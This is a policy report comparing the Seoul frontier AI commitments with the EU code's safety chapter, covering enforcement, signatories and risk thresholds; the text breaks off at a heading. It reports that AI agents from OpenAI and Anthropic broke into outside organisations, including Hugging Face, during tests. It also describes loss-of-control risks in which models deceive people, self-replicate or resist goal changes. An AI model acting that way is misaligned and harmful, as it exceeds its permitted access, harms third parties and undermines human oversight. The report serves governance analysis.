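# The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments and the EU code's safety and security chapter compared

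## What are the two documents and how can they be compared?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) are voluntary promises about the most capable AI models. Sixteen companies made them on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit. On 10 July 2025, the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the code), which companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter, one of three, covers many of the same topics as the Seoul commitments, including how to assess what a model could do, when to hold it back, and what to tell governments and the public.

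The chapter never mentions the Seoul commitments and did not replace them. A company that signed both documents has made both sets of promises, so any Seoul promise with no counterpart in the chapter still applies, at least on paper.

### The Seoul commitments

The United Kingdom and the Republic of Korea jointly hosted the summit and announced the promises. In *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the UK government presented them as a continuation of what companies agreed at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and of the US Voluntary Commitments and the Hiroshima Code of Conduct. The sixteen companies included Amazon, Google and OpenAI, as well as Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. More companies joined later. The EU also attended the summit and joined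 other governments in a separate statement, which the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces.

The official text of the companies' commitments is on the UK government's website as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). It is about two pages long and opens with each company's promise to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework here is a company's own document on how it measures the dangers of its models and what it will do about them. Eight numbered paragraphs then list what the companies will do, grouped under three outcomes.

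Outcome 1 is that companies identify, assess and manage risks. They will:

- I: assess the risks of a model or system across its life, including before they deploy it;
- II: set thresholds, the points at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and check whether a model has crossed them;
- III: explain how they will choose and apply mitigations that keep risks within the thresholds;
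- IV: set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and in the extreme not develop or deploy it at all;
- V: keep investing in their ability to do all of this.

Outcome 2 is accountability, and has a single paragraph:

- VI: adhere to paragraphs I–V, and assign the roles, responsibilities and resources for doing so.

Outcome 3 is transparency towards outsiders:

- VII: tell the public how they are implementing the promises, with exceptions, and share more detail with trusted actors such as their home governments;
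- VIII: explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it.

A separate list of best practices comes before these paragraphs, and a reader who goes straight to the numbers will miss it. In it the companies affirm that they will:

- have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming);
- work toward sharing information;
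- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft and insiders;
- reward third parties who find and report flaws;
- help users recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- report publicly what their models can and cannot do, and which uses are suitable;
- prioritise research on risks to society;
- build AI that helps with "the world's greatest challenges".

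Several of these have no equivalent in paragraphs I–VIII, so a comparison that left out the list would miss some of what the companies promised. The companies' approaches also "may evolve", provided that the companies say so publicly and give reasons.

### The code and its safety chapter

The code is based on a statute, the EU AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a copy of the relevant provision with definitions added, lists four duties for providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Providers must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a model and offers it on the EU market. "Systemic risk" is the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most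 advanced models.

The Act states these duties in a few lines. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the Act does not make clear what "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" would mean in practice. Article 56 therefore provides for codes of practice, and Article 55 lets providers rely on such a code until a European technical standard exists.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, appointed independent experts to write the code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, as the Commission explained in *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). Working Group 1 dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three produced the safety and security chapter: Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, Yoshua Bengio the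 one on technical mitigation and Marietje Schaake the one on governance. Bengio had also welcomed the Seoul commitments in the British government's press release, adding that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

Three drafts of the code preceded the final text, on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Around 1,000 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). In the third draft, the chairs proposed sixteen safety and security commitments, and the Commission hoped for a final code in May. The final code came out in July with ten such commitments. The lower number doesn't prove that the duties shrank, because a single commitment can contain many measures.

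The chapter is on the Commission's own page, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Its signatories commit to:

1. adopt a Framework, a company-wide document on how they assess and manage systemic risk, and keep it up to date;
2. identify the systemic risks of each model;
3. analyse each of those risks, with model evaluations among other methods;
4. decide whether the risks are acceptable, and proceed only if they are;
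5. put safety mitigations in place, such as filters or staged access;
6. protect the model and its infrastructure against theft and unauthorised access;
7. give the AI Office a Model Report on each model's risks and safeguards;
8. assign responsibility for systemic risk inside the company;
9. track serious incidents and report them;
10. keep records, and publish summaries of the Framework and Model Reports where necessary.

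Much of the Seoul text is recognisable in the EU code's safety and security chapter. The chapter's commitments 2 and 3 correspond to paragraph I of the Seoul text, commitment 4 to paragraphs II and IV, commitments 5 and 6 to paragraph III, and commitment 8 to paragraph VI. Commitment 9 has no numbered counterpart in the Seoul text.

### "Frontier AI" and "model with systemic risk"

The two texts define the models they cover in almost the same words. In the Seoul commitments, frontier AI means highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The AI Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, which it defines as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Both definitions are relative, so what they cover changes as the best models improve. The European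 Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives the test as whether a model is among the most advanced "at that point in time" or has an equivalent impact.

The Act adds a numerical threshold and someone to apply it. Under the wording in force since July 2026, given in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary calculations, such as multiplications) in total. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would then need 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the threshold. CSET gives a threshold a hundred times lower, 10²³ operations, for counting as a general-purpose model at all.

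A provider whose model is above the threshold may contest the presumption by arguing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge explained in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It can change the threshold as training becomes more efficient. The Seoul text sets no numerical threshold and gives no authority the power to designate models, so in practice each company decides whether its own model is at the frontier.

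The Seoul definition and the Act treat older models differently. CSET placed GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet above the 10²⁵ threshold in July 2025. Neither is among the most advanced models in October 2026, so on a literal reading both now fall outside the Seoul definition. The Act's presumption still applies to them until the provider rebuts it or the Commission changes the threshold.

The Seoul commitments are also wider in that they cover systems as well as models. A system is the product that a company builds around a model, such as a chatbot with its tools and filters. The chapter applies only to providers of models. When they assess a model, they should consider, as far as they can foresee, the software around it and the computing power it will have in use. But a company whose only product is a system built on somebody else's model has no duties under the chapter.

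The Seoul text also has no territorial limit, whereas the EU chapter covers systemic risks, which by definition must have a significant impact on the EU market. This difference may matter less in practice. CSET thought companies were unlikely to train separate models for separate jurisdictions, given the cost of training one above 10²⁵ operations.

The two documents also cover different risks. The Seoul commitments concern "severe risks", which the companies neither defined nor listed. The chapter names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights. A company could have met the Seoul commitments, but not the chapter's requirements, with a framework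 that covered only biological weapons and hacking.

### Two pages of outcomes, forty pages of procedure

The chapter is forty pages long. About half of it contains its commitments and their measures, and most of the rest is a glossary and technical appendices. The Seoul commitments state what the companies will achieve and leave the method to each firm. This was probably necessary for sixteen companies from three continents to sign, some of which had no safety framework yet. The chapter, by contrast, turns a short statute into steps that a regulator can check.

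The longer text is not always the stricter one. In paragraph VI of the Seoul commitments, companies promise to review their governance frameworks "continuously". Under the chapter, a signatory must assess its Framework every twelve months, or sooner if it has reason to think that the Framework is failing or that the company is not following it. Taken literally, "continuously" is the more demanding standard, but a missed twelve-month deadline is much easier to identify than a failure to review continuously. The yearly assessment must also record each case in which the company departed from its own Framework, with the reasons. A comparison therefore has to consider both how much a duty covers and how precisely it is defined, because a narrow, precise duty can be more binding than a general one.

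### The test for each promise

This report compares each promise by who must act, what triggers the duty, who receives the result and which qualifiers apply. One example is the promise to assess a model's risks.

| | Seoul, paragraph I | The chapter, mainly Measure 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | A company with a frontier model or system | A signatory with a general-purpose model with systemic risk |
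| Trigger | Deployment; also before and during training | Full assessment before placing on the market (first making the model available in the EU) and again when circumstances change; lighter evaluations throughout the model's life |
| Who receives the result | Nobody named in this paragraph | The AI Office, in the Model Report |
| Qualifiers | "As appropriate", for assessment before and during training | Lighter evaluations come at "appropriate" points, which the company must describe and justify in its Framework; it need not repeat work that is still valid |

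By this comparison, the EU text is stronger than the Seoul commitments. It adds a named recipient and repeat assessments, and a company must decide in advance when it will test during development. The EU text is weaker only in its territorial scope, because the full assessment depends on release in the EU.

The same qualifier can mean different things in the two texts. The Seoul commitments do not define "as appropriate", and a company can read it as "if we see fit". The chapter's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, so a signatory that skips a step must be able to argue that the step was not needed for that purpose. The glossary also separates "best practice", which is what providers accept as the best available, from "state of the art", which goes beyond it. The Seoul companies promised current best practices, while the chapter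 often requires at least the state of the art. However, some of the chapter's qualifiers can remove a duty altogether, such as "if and insofar as necessary", which applies to publication.

After these questions, each promise goes into one of five classes. A promise is strengthened if the chapter applies it in more situations, names a more definite recipient or leaves fewer ways to avoid it, and weakened if the chapter does the reverse. It is kept if only the wording differs. It is dropped if it has no counterpart in the chapter, even if another part of EU law covers the subject. A duty that appears only in the chapter counts as added. Some promises have to be split, because a company may owe the regulator more than it did under the Seoul commitments but owe the public less, and a single label would hide that change.

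## Who is bound, and what happens when a promise is broken?

Nobody enforces the Seoul commitments. The text names no body that would receive reports, check whether a company has kept its word, or decide what to do if it hasn't. It contains no complaints procedure, no fine, no way to remove a company from the list of participants, and no consequence for missing its one firm deadline, the Paris summit. The UK government keeps the list and last added names on 7 February 2025, but the commitments give it no power over the companies.

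Publicity is the remaining means of enforcing the Seoul commitments. Outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its published framework and complain if the two differ. A company that breaks a promise may lose some reputation or a few customers. If it advertised the promise and then ignored it, it might also violate consumer law, which in many countries forbids companies to mislead customers. Such a case would be about the advertising, and the Seoul text would not strengthen it.

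### How the AI Act gives the code its force

The code is voluntary too, but Article 55 of the AI Act binds every provider that places a model with systemic risk on the EU market, whether or not the provider has signed anything. According to the European Commission, this applies wherever the provider is based. An open licence does not exempt a provider either. The Act excuses some openly licensed models from documentation duties, but Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) pointed out that this relief does not extend to models with systemic risk.

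The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that following the code adequately shows compliance with these duties. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than they would get by proving compliance another way. Signatories also have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the code consistently, so they have some say in how its vaguer phrases are interpreted.

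A company that does not sign the code has more to explain. Article 55, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The company may well succeed, since its duty is to manage the risk and the code is only one way to do that.

Signing the code and adhering to it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act either, as the drafters wrote in the code itself. Lawmakers confirmed this when they amended the Act in July 2026, writing in a recital to the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and grant no presumption of conformity. Following the code gives a company only a good argument that it complies, whereas a company that follows a European technical standard is presumed compliant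 on the points the standard covers unless somebody shows otherwise.

The same law amended Article 56 to remove the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal legal act and give it general validity across the EU, which could have made the code stronger. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in the Act, publishes its assessment, and keeps monitoring whether the code achieves its objectives.

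Suppose a signatory's Framework promises a certain test before release and the company skips it. The company has broken the code, but the Commission can't fine it for that alone, because the Act punishes only infringements of the Act itself. The Commission would have to show that without the test the company failed in its statutory duty to evaluate the model or to assess its risks. The Framework would probably be the best evidence, since the company had written in it that the test was needed.

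### When the duties and powers begin

Three dates matter for general-purpose models:

- 2 August 2025: the duties began to apply to newly released models.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission gained its enforcement powers, including fines.
- 2 August 2027: models that were already on the EU market before August 2025 must comply.

GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, both came out before August 2025, so their providers have until August 2027 to make them comply. A company can therefore have to meet the full set of duties for its newest model but not yet for an older one it still sells.

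The Digital Omnibus amendments delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, but they did not delay the duties of model providers or the Commission's power to fine them. Press coverage often described the Omnibus as a postponement of the Act, a description that The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) calls incomplete.

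In the year before August 2026, providers had duties that the Commission could not yet enforce. Article 101, on fines, doesn't specify whether the Commission may later punish a breach that ended before then. This matters because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

### Which Seoul companies signed the code?

Magic, MiniMax, 01.AI and NVIDIA later joined the original sixteen Seoul companies. The table compares those twenty with the European Commission's list of code signatories as of September 2026.

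| Company | Based in | Joined Seoul | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | United States | May 2024 | Signed |
| Anthropic | United States | May 2024 | Signed |
| Cohere | Canada | May 2024 | Signed |
| Google | United States | May 2024 | Signed |
| IBM | United States | May 2024 | Signed |
| Microsoft | United States | May 2024 | Signed |
| Mistral AI | France | May 2024 | Signed |
| OpenAI | United States | May 2024 | Signed |
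| xAI | United States | May 2024 | Signed the safety and security chapter only |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | May 2024 | Not signed |
| Inflection AI | United States | May 2024 | Not signed |
| Meta | United States | May 2024 | Refused |
| Naver | South Korea | May 2024 | Not signed |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | May 2024 | Not signed |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | May 2024 | Not signed |
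| Zhipu.ai | China | May 2024 | Not signed |
| Magic | United States | Later | Not signed |
| MiniMax | China | Later | Not signed |
| 01.AI | China | Later | Not signed |
| NVIDIA | United States | Later | Not signed |

Nine of the twenty Seoul signatories accepted the safety and security chapter, and all nine were among the original sixteen. Thirteen other companies, including Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and ServiceNow, signed the code but had not joined the Seoul commitments. Few of these thirteen are likely to have a model with systemic risk, so the safety chapter probably has no practical effect on most of them yet.

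xAI objected to the copyright rules in the code, which it called over-reach, and signed only the safety chapter. It has to prove by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. On safety it stands where OpenAI and Google stand.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced the decision on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025, eight days after the code came out. He argued that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and that some of its measures went far beyond the AI Act. The Commission replied that Meta would have to comply with the Act anyway, and that companies that did not sign might face closer scrutiny from the AI Office.

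Kaplan's second reason has some merit, because some of the chapter's measures, such as published summaries, do not appear in Article 55. But any document that explains how to carry out a general duty will contain details that the duty lacks. His point about uncertainty is harder to accept, because a company outside the code has to persuade the Commission to accept a method that nobody has agreed in advance. The lawmakers' remark about "limited legal effect" does give his point a little support, since it means that signatories got less certainty than a technical standard would have given them.

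### What the missing companies mean for reach

Seven of the eleven companies that have not signed the code are Chinese, Korean or Emirati. A large part of the Seoul commitments' appeal was that these companies had signed the same document as the American laboratories, which the code did not achieve.

How much that matters depends on where a company offers its models. If Zhipu.ai places a model with systemic risk on the EU market, Article 55 applies even if the company hasn't signed the code, and the Commission can question it like any other provider. Arab 48 reported that the Commission's first requests for information went to Chinese companies too. If the company keeps the model out of the EU, the Act's duties don't apply and it is bound only by its Seoul promise. Some of the seven may have no model that would qualify, so a blank in the table doesn't prove that a company is avoiding a duty.

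Openly released models make enforcement harder. A European firm can download a Chinese model, adapt it and build a product on it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a firm that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only in exceptional cases. The original developer therefore usually remains responsible for the model's risks, even if it has no staff or property in Europe. The Act requires foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU, so the AI Office has someone to contact. Collecting a fine from a company with no European assets would be harder, and the Commission's main leverage over such a company is access to the EU market.

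### What the Commission can do

The AI Office prefers to start with conversation. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it describes technical compliance dialogues as its "first tool of choice" and says that it may turn to its formal powers when these are not enough. A formal case would normally move through four steps:

1. The Commission asks the provider for documents and information. The request must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, according to the summary of the European Commission's *Article 91*.
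2. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission evaluates the model itself under Article 92, and the provider must give it access.
3. The Commission requests measures under Article 93. These range from better safeguards to restricting the model on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.
4. The Commission imposes a fine under Article 101.

A provider that ignores a request, the third step, risks a fine. The first point of the European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and representatives. It doesn't mention Article 55, which covers safety testing. The Commission can request safety improvements only after it has evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. It can also go straight to restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, on the sole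 condition that the step is necessary and appropriate. On paper, the Commission can therefore make a provider finish its copyright policy more easily than it can make it fix its safety testing, though the threat of a fine for breaching Article 55 may make up for this in practice.

Article 93 also contains the only mechanism that turns a company's promise into a legal duty. If a provider in dialogue with the AI Office offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can issue a decision that makes the offer binding and ends the case. A provider that then broke its promise would be breaching a legal duty, unlike a company that broke a Seoul commitment.

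The maximum fine under the European Commission's *Article 101* is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. Before fining a provider, the Commission must find that it acted intentionally or negligently, tell it the preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In setting the amount, the Commission must take account of commitments made in a code of practice. The article doesn't specify whether these raise or lower the fine, but presumably a company that kept to the code would pay less.

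### Small companies

Small providers get little relief from these fines. The *Digital Omnibus* extended several of the Act's concessions to "small mid-caps", companies too large to count as small businesses but with fewer than 750 employees. One of these concessions caps fines at the lower of the percentage and the fixed amount. But that cap is in Article 99, which covers other infringements, and the *Omnibus* did not add it to Article 101.

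For a company with a turnover of €100 million, a fine under Article 99 with the same two limits of 3% and €15 million could reach at most €3 million, while a fine under Article 101 could reach €15 million, or 15% of turnover. A well-funded young laboratory with few customers could easily have a turnover this low. The Commission must still keep any fine proportionate, which would protect such a company from the worst case.

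The EU code's relief for smaller signatories is limited to reporting. Article 56 requires reporting under a code to reflect differences in size and capacity, and under the chapter, smaller signatories may be excused from some reporting commitments. The Seoul commitments make no distinction by size.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission used its new powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

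There were two sets of information requests, which news reports tended to merge. According to Mondaq, one set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, independent external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The other went to more than thirty companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks. The figure of "more than 30 companies" in cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* and elsewhere is therefore a poor guide to how many companies had to answer questions about safety.

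Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, reported that the AI Office titled its letters "Simple request for information". For AI systems, the amended Act uses that phrase for a request that the company is free to ignore. For models, Article 101 makes no such exception, and lists failure to comply with a request under Article 91 as a ground for a fine. Nobody has had to test whether a company could ignore the letters, because all the companies replied, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. In November the AI Office was still analysing the answers.

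*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked into outside organisations during tests. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient. On 6 November the AI Office sent them further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which of them affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists in Lisbon about the questions. She said that information requests always come first and that opening investigations was also possible, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). This suggests that "investigating" had been too strong a word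 in October.

Whether the Act applies at all may depend on which models were involved. Lawyers quoted in Constantin's article argue that the Act doesn't cover testing because it exempts research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model does exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development, which would mean little if the Act covered nothing before release. The lawyers' argument is strongest for a model that the company had never released, and much weaker for one that was already on sale in Europe when the company tested it.

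No formal decision or fine against a model provider, and no amendment of the code, had become public by early December 2026. The only publicly known measures were still requests for information. The AI Office has meanwhile set up tools for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to Mätzler, so it is at least preparing to do more than request information.

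### How much does the link to law change?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, the Seoul commitments did not oblige the company to answer anyone's questions. Under the AI Act, the Commission could question OpenAI and threaten a fine if it did not answer. This gives some support to the view that the code matters because a regulator with real powers backs it, but those powers come from the Act, and the Commission would have had them even if OpenAI had never signed the code.

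The code itself seems to have a less direct effect, by influencing how officials interpret the law. Virkkunen told the journalists in Lisbon that the AI Act obliges providers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. Article 55 requires testing but doesn't say who must do it. The requirement for outside testers comes from the chapter. She may have been speaking loosely, but if the AI Office reads Article 55 the same way, the chapter will set the standard for Meta as well as for the companies that signed it. This would also prove Kaplan partly right about how far the code goes beyond the Act.

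The opposing view is that a voluntary code changes little when companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk, because a company can keep any promise if its criteria are lenient enough. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders that makes a related complaint. The signatories, who include The Future Society, other civil society groups and researchers such as Stuart Russell, argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They argue that the EU should build the capacity to check those claims, including claims about computing power and test results. They also ask the Commission to use its full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

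The record so far supports part of this complaint. Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, although providers must report serious ones. The *Digital Omnibus* says that the AI Office must have adequate resources, but makes this subject to the EU's ordinary budget process, so the funding is not guaranteed.

The sceptics seem right about signing the code but too pessimistic about the law. Signing mostly determines how a company shows that it complies, but the AI Act lets the Commission reject that evidence. If the AI Office accepts whatever criteria companies propose, the chapter will work much like the Seoul commitments, with better records. A single decision that a company's criteria fall short of Article 55 would change that, because every other provider would then have to reconsider its own criteria.

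## Who decides how much risk is too much?

Under both documents, the company that builds a model decides how much risk is too much. Neither contains a limit that every company must respect, such as a maximum chance of a given number of deaths. The documents differ in which risks a company must examine, how it sets its limits, and who can question the result.

### What the Seoul companies promised

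When companies assess a model under paragraph I of the Seoul commitments, they should consider what it can do, the context in which they develop and deploy it, and how well their safeguards work against foreseeable use and misuse. Under paragraph II, they set their thresholds and monitor how close a model is to crossing them.

The UK government's text also describes how companies should arrive at these thresholds. They should:

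- define them with input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate";
- align them with relevant international agreements to which those governments are party;
- explain how they decided on them;
- give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk.

All four points use the word "should", while the duty to set thresholds uses "will". A company that set its thresholds without consulting anyone would have ignored an expectation but could still claim to have kept the main promise.

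A company's home government is the government of the country where it has its headquarters. Seven of the nine companies that signed both documents are American, so most of them would consult the US government. The EU institutions have no role under this paragraph.

A note at the end of the Seoul text lets companies define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment contexts or other relevant factors. The note adds that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". It doesn't specify who should be able to make that assessment, or whether two people looking at the same evidence should reach the same answer.

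### From a list of dangers to a decision

The chapter breaks the same judgement into steps. Under Commitments 2 to 4 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a signatory that wants to release a new model must:

1. identify the model's systemic risks, which always include four named ones;
2. write scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm;
3. gather information that doesn't depend on the model, such as past incidents and expert opinion;
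4. evaluate the model, partly with open-ended tests that might reveal behaviour nobody expected;
5. model the risk, which means tracing the pathways from the model to the harm;
6. estimate how probable and how severe the harm is;
7. apply its risk tiers or other criteria, with a safety margin;
8. decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.

For cyber-attacks, for example, a company might write a scenario in which a criminal group with little technical skill uses the model to shut down a hospital's network. It would look up how past attacks on hospitals unfolded and how much skill they took. It would then test whether the model can break into a copy of such a network, work out which parts of the attack the criminals would still have to do themselves, and estimate how likely the attack is and how much damage it would cause.

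The estimate in step 6 can be vague. A company may give a percentage range combined with a range of damage in euros, but the chapter also accepts a label such as "moderate" or "critical". It can therefore call a risk moderate without revealing how many deaths it has in mind. However, the chapter requires estimation methods that are at least state of the art, so the AI Office could object to a bare label if better methods were available.

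There is a reasonable case for this leniency. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how other industries measure danger and how researchers have tried to adapt those methods to AI, and found no consensus on how to estimate the likelihood of the worst outcomes. Without such a consensus, a company forced to produce a precise percentage might have invented one.

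### The four risks that every signatory must examine

The chapter describes its four named risks as follows:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks.** The model could enable attacks or accidents, for example by making it significantly easier for malicious people to design, acquire or use a weapon.
- **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model, perhaps because it deceives them, copies itself or resists changes to its goals.
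- **Cyber offence.** The model could enable large and sophisticated cyber-attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure, for example by finding software flaws automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model could enable someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

Governments had already named some of these risks. The day after the companies made their commitments in Seoul, 27 countries and the EU agreed that severe risks could come from AI that helps non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons, or that evades human oversight. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists manipulation, deception and autonomous replication as ways a model might escape oversight. The chapter's list covers all of these and adds cyber-attacks, radiological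 and nuclear weapons, and the manipulation of whole populations.

Raman and colleagues found that the frameworks of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already dealt with CBRN weapons, cyber-attacks and autonomy, but that only some frameworks considered persuasion. The code's list of four risks therefore probably changed most for companies with thinner frameworks, and for manipulation, which even some of the leading laboratories had left out. The list still clearly strengthens the Seoul promise, because no signatory can now decide that one of the four risks is not severe enough to examine.

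Civil society groups wanted a longer list of selected risks. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) criticized the March 2025 draft for leaving out discrimination and privacy, even though the AI Act expressly mentions them. The final chapter didn't add them to the four selected risks, but a signatory must consider both when compiling its wider list of possible risks, along with dangers such as concentration of power and child sexual abuse material.

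A company can still drop a risk from that wider list if the risk isn't systemic, but it can't drop any of the four named risks this way. For instance, it could argue that discrimination isn't specific to frontier models because weaker models discriminate too.

The chapter also describes CBRN and cyber risks partly in terms of "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" without specifying a baseline. A company could compare its model with an internet search or with the models its competitors already sell. Raman and colleagues warn against relying on the second comparison, because each release then makes the next one look normal. If each new model were 5% more useful to an attacker than the last, the fifteenth would be about twice as useful as the original model (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08), even though no single increase would have looked significant.

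### What a risk tier must look like

Once a company has identified its risks, it needs limits to compare them with. For each of the four named risks, the chapter requires risk tiers, which are levels of danger that the company defines in its Framework. These tiers must:

- use model capabilities in their definition, although a company may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or estimates of risk;
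- be measurable;
- include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

For other systemic risks, a company may use different acceptance criteria if tiers don't suit the risk. For example, capability tiers are hard to define for discrimination, since a model can discriminate because it is bad at a task.

The emphasis on capabilities settles an argument among researchers, at least for now. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish a capability threshold, which describes what a model can do, from a risk threshold, which describes how much harm is too much. One of their examples of a risk threshold is that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled because the limit refers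 directly to the harm people care about. But somebody has to estimate the likelihood, and according to Raman and colleagues, estimates for rare or new disasters may give a very broad range instead of a clear line.

Anderljung later became one of the chapter's vice-chairs, and the chapter combines both approaches. A company must include capabilities in its tiers, but it must also estimate probability and severity and consider those estimates when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments could choose either approach or a different one.

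How a company defines its risk thresholds affects how much it can rely on its safeguards. The Seoul text lets a company define a threshold by its "implemented safeguards". For example, the threshold could be "a model that, with our filters switched on, helps an attacker". A very dangerous model behind a good filter would never reach it. Under the chapter, a model with the relevant capability reaches the tier whether or not it has a filter, and the company must then show that the filter is good enough. Raman and colleagues go further, recommending that some thresholds ignore safeguards altogether, because in early 2025 people could get round nearly all of them.

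The other two requirements respond to criticism of the companies' early frameworks. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) collected complaints that thresholds were too loose. For example, OpenAI's 2023 framework referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with CBRN weapons, and observers could reasonably disagree about what that meant. Anthropic had not finished defining its highest thresholds, so nobody could tell where its scale ended. The chapter requires a company to have at least the next tier defined at all times.

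Some of this vagueness lasted. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) reported that Anthropic described itself as "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". Instead, Anthropic kept a list of worrying CBRN capabilities, which it shared only with selected organisations such as the AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its caution may be honest, and publishing a detailed list of dangerous capabilities could do harm. But as a signatory of the code, it needs a measurable tier for CBRN risks even if it is uncertain how to choose one.

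The chapter's glossary doesn't define "measurable", which makes the word weaker than it sounds. A test score is clearly measurable, but so, perhaps, is a panel of biologists' rating of a model's help from one to five, although a different panel might give a different rating. The chapter would be stricter if it required separate evaluators with the same information to reach the same result, a standard that British government guidance recommended before the Seoul summit.

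### How a safety margin can change the outcome

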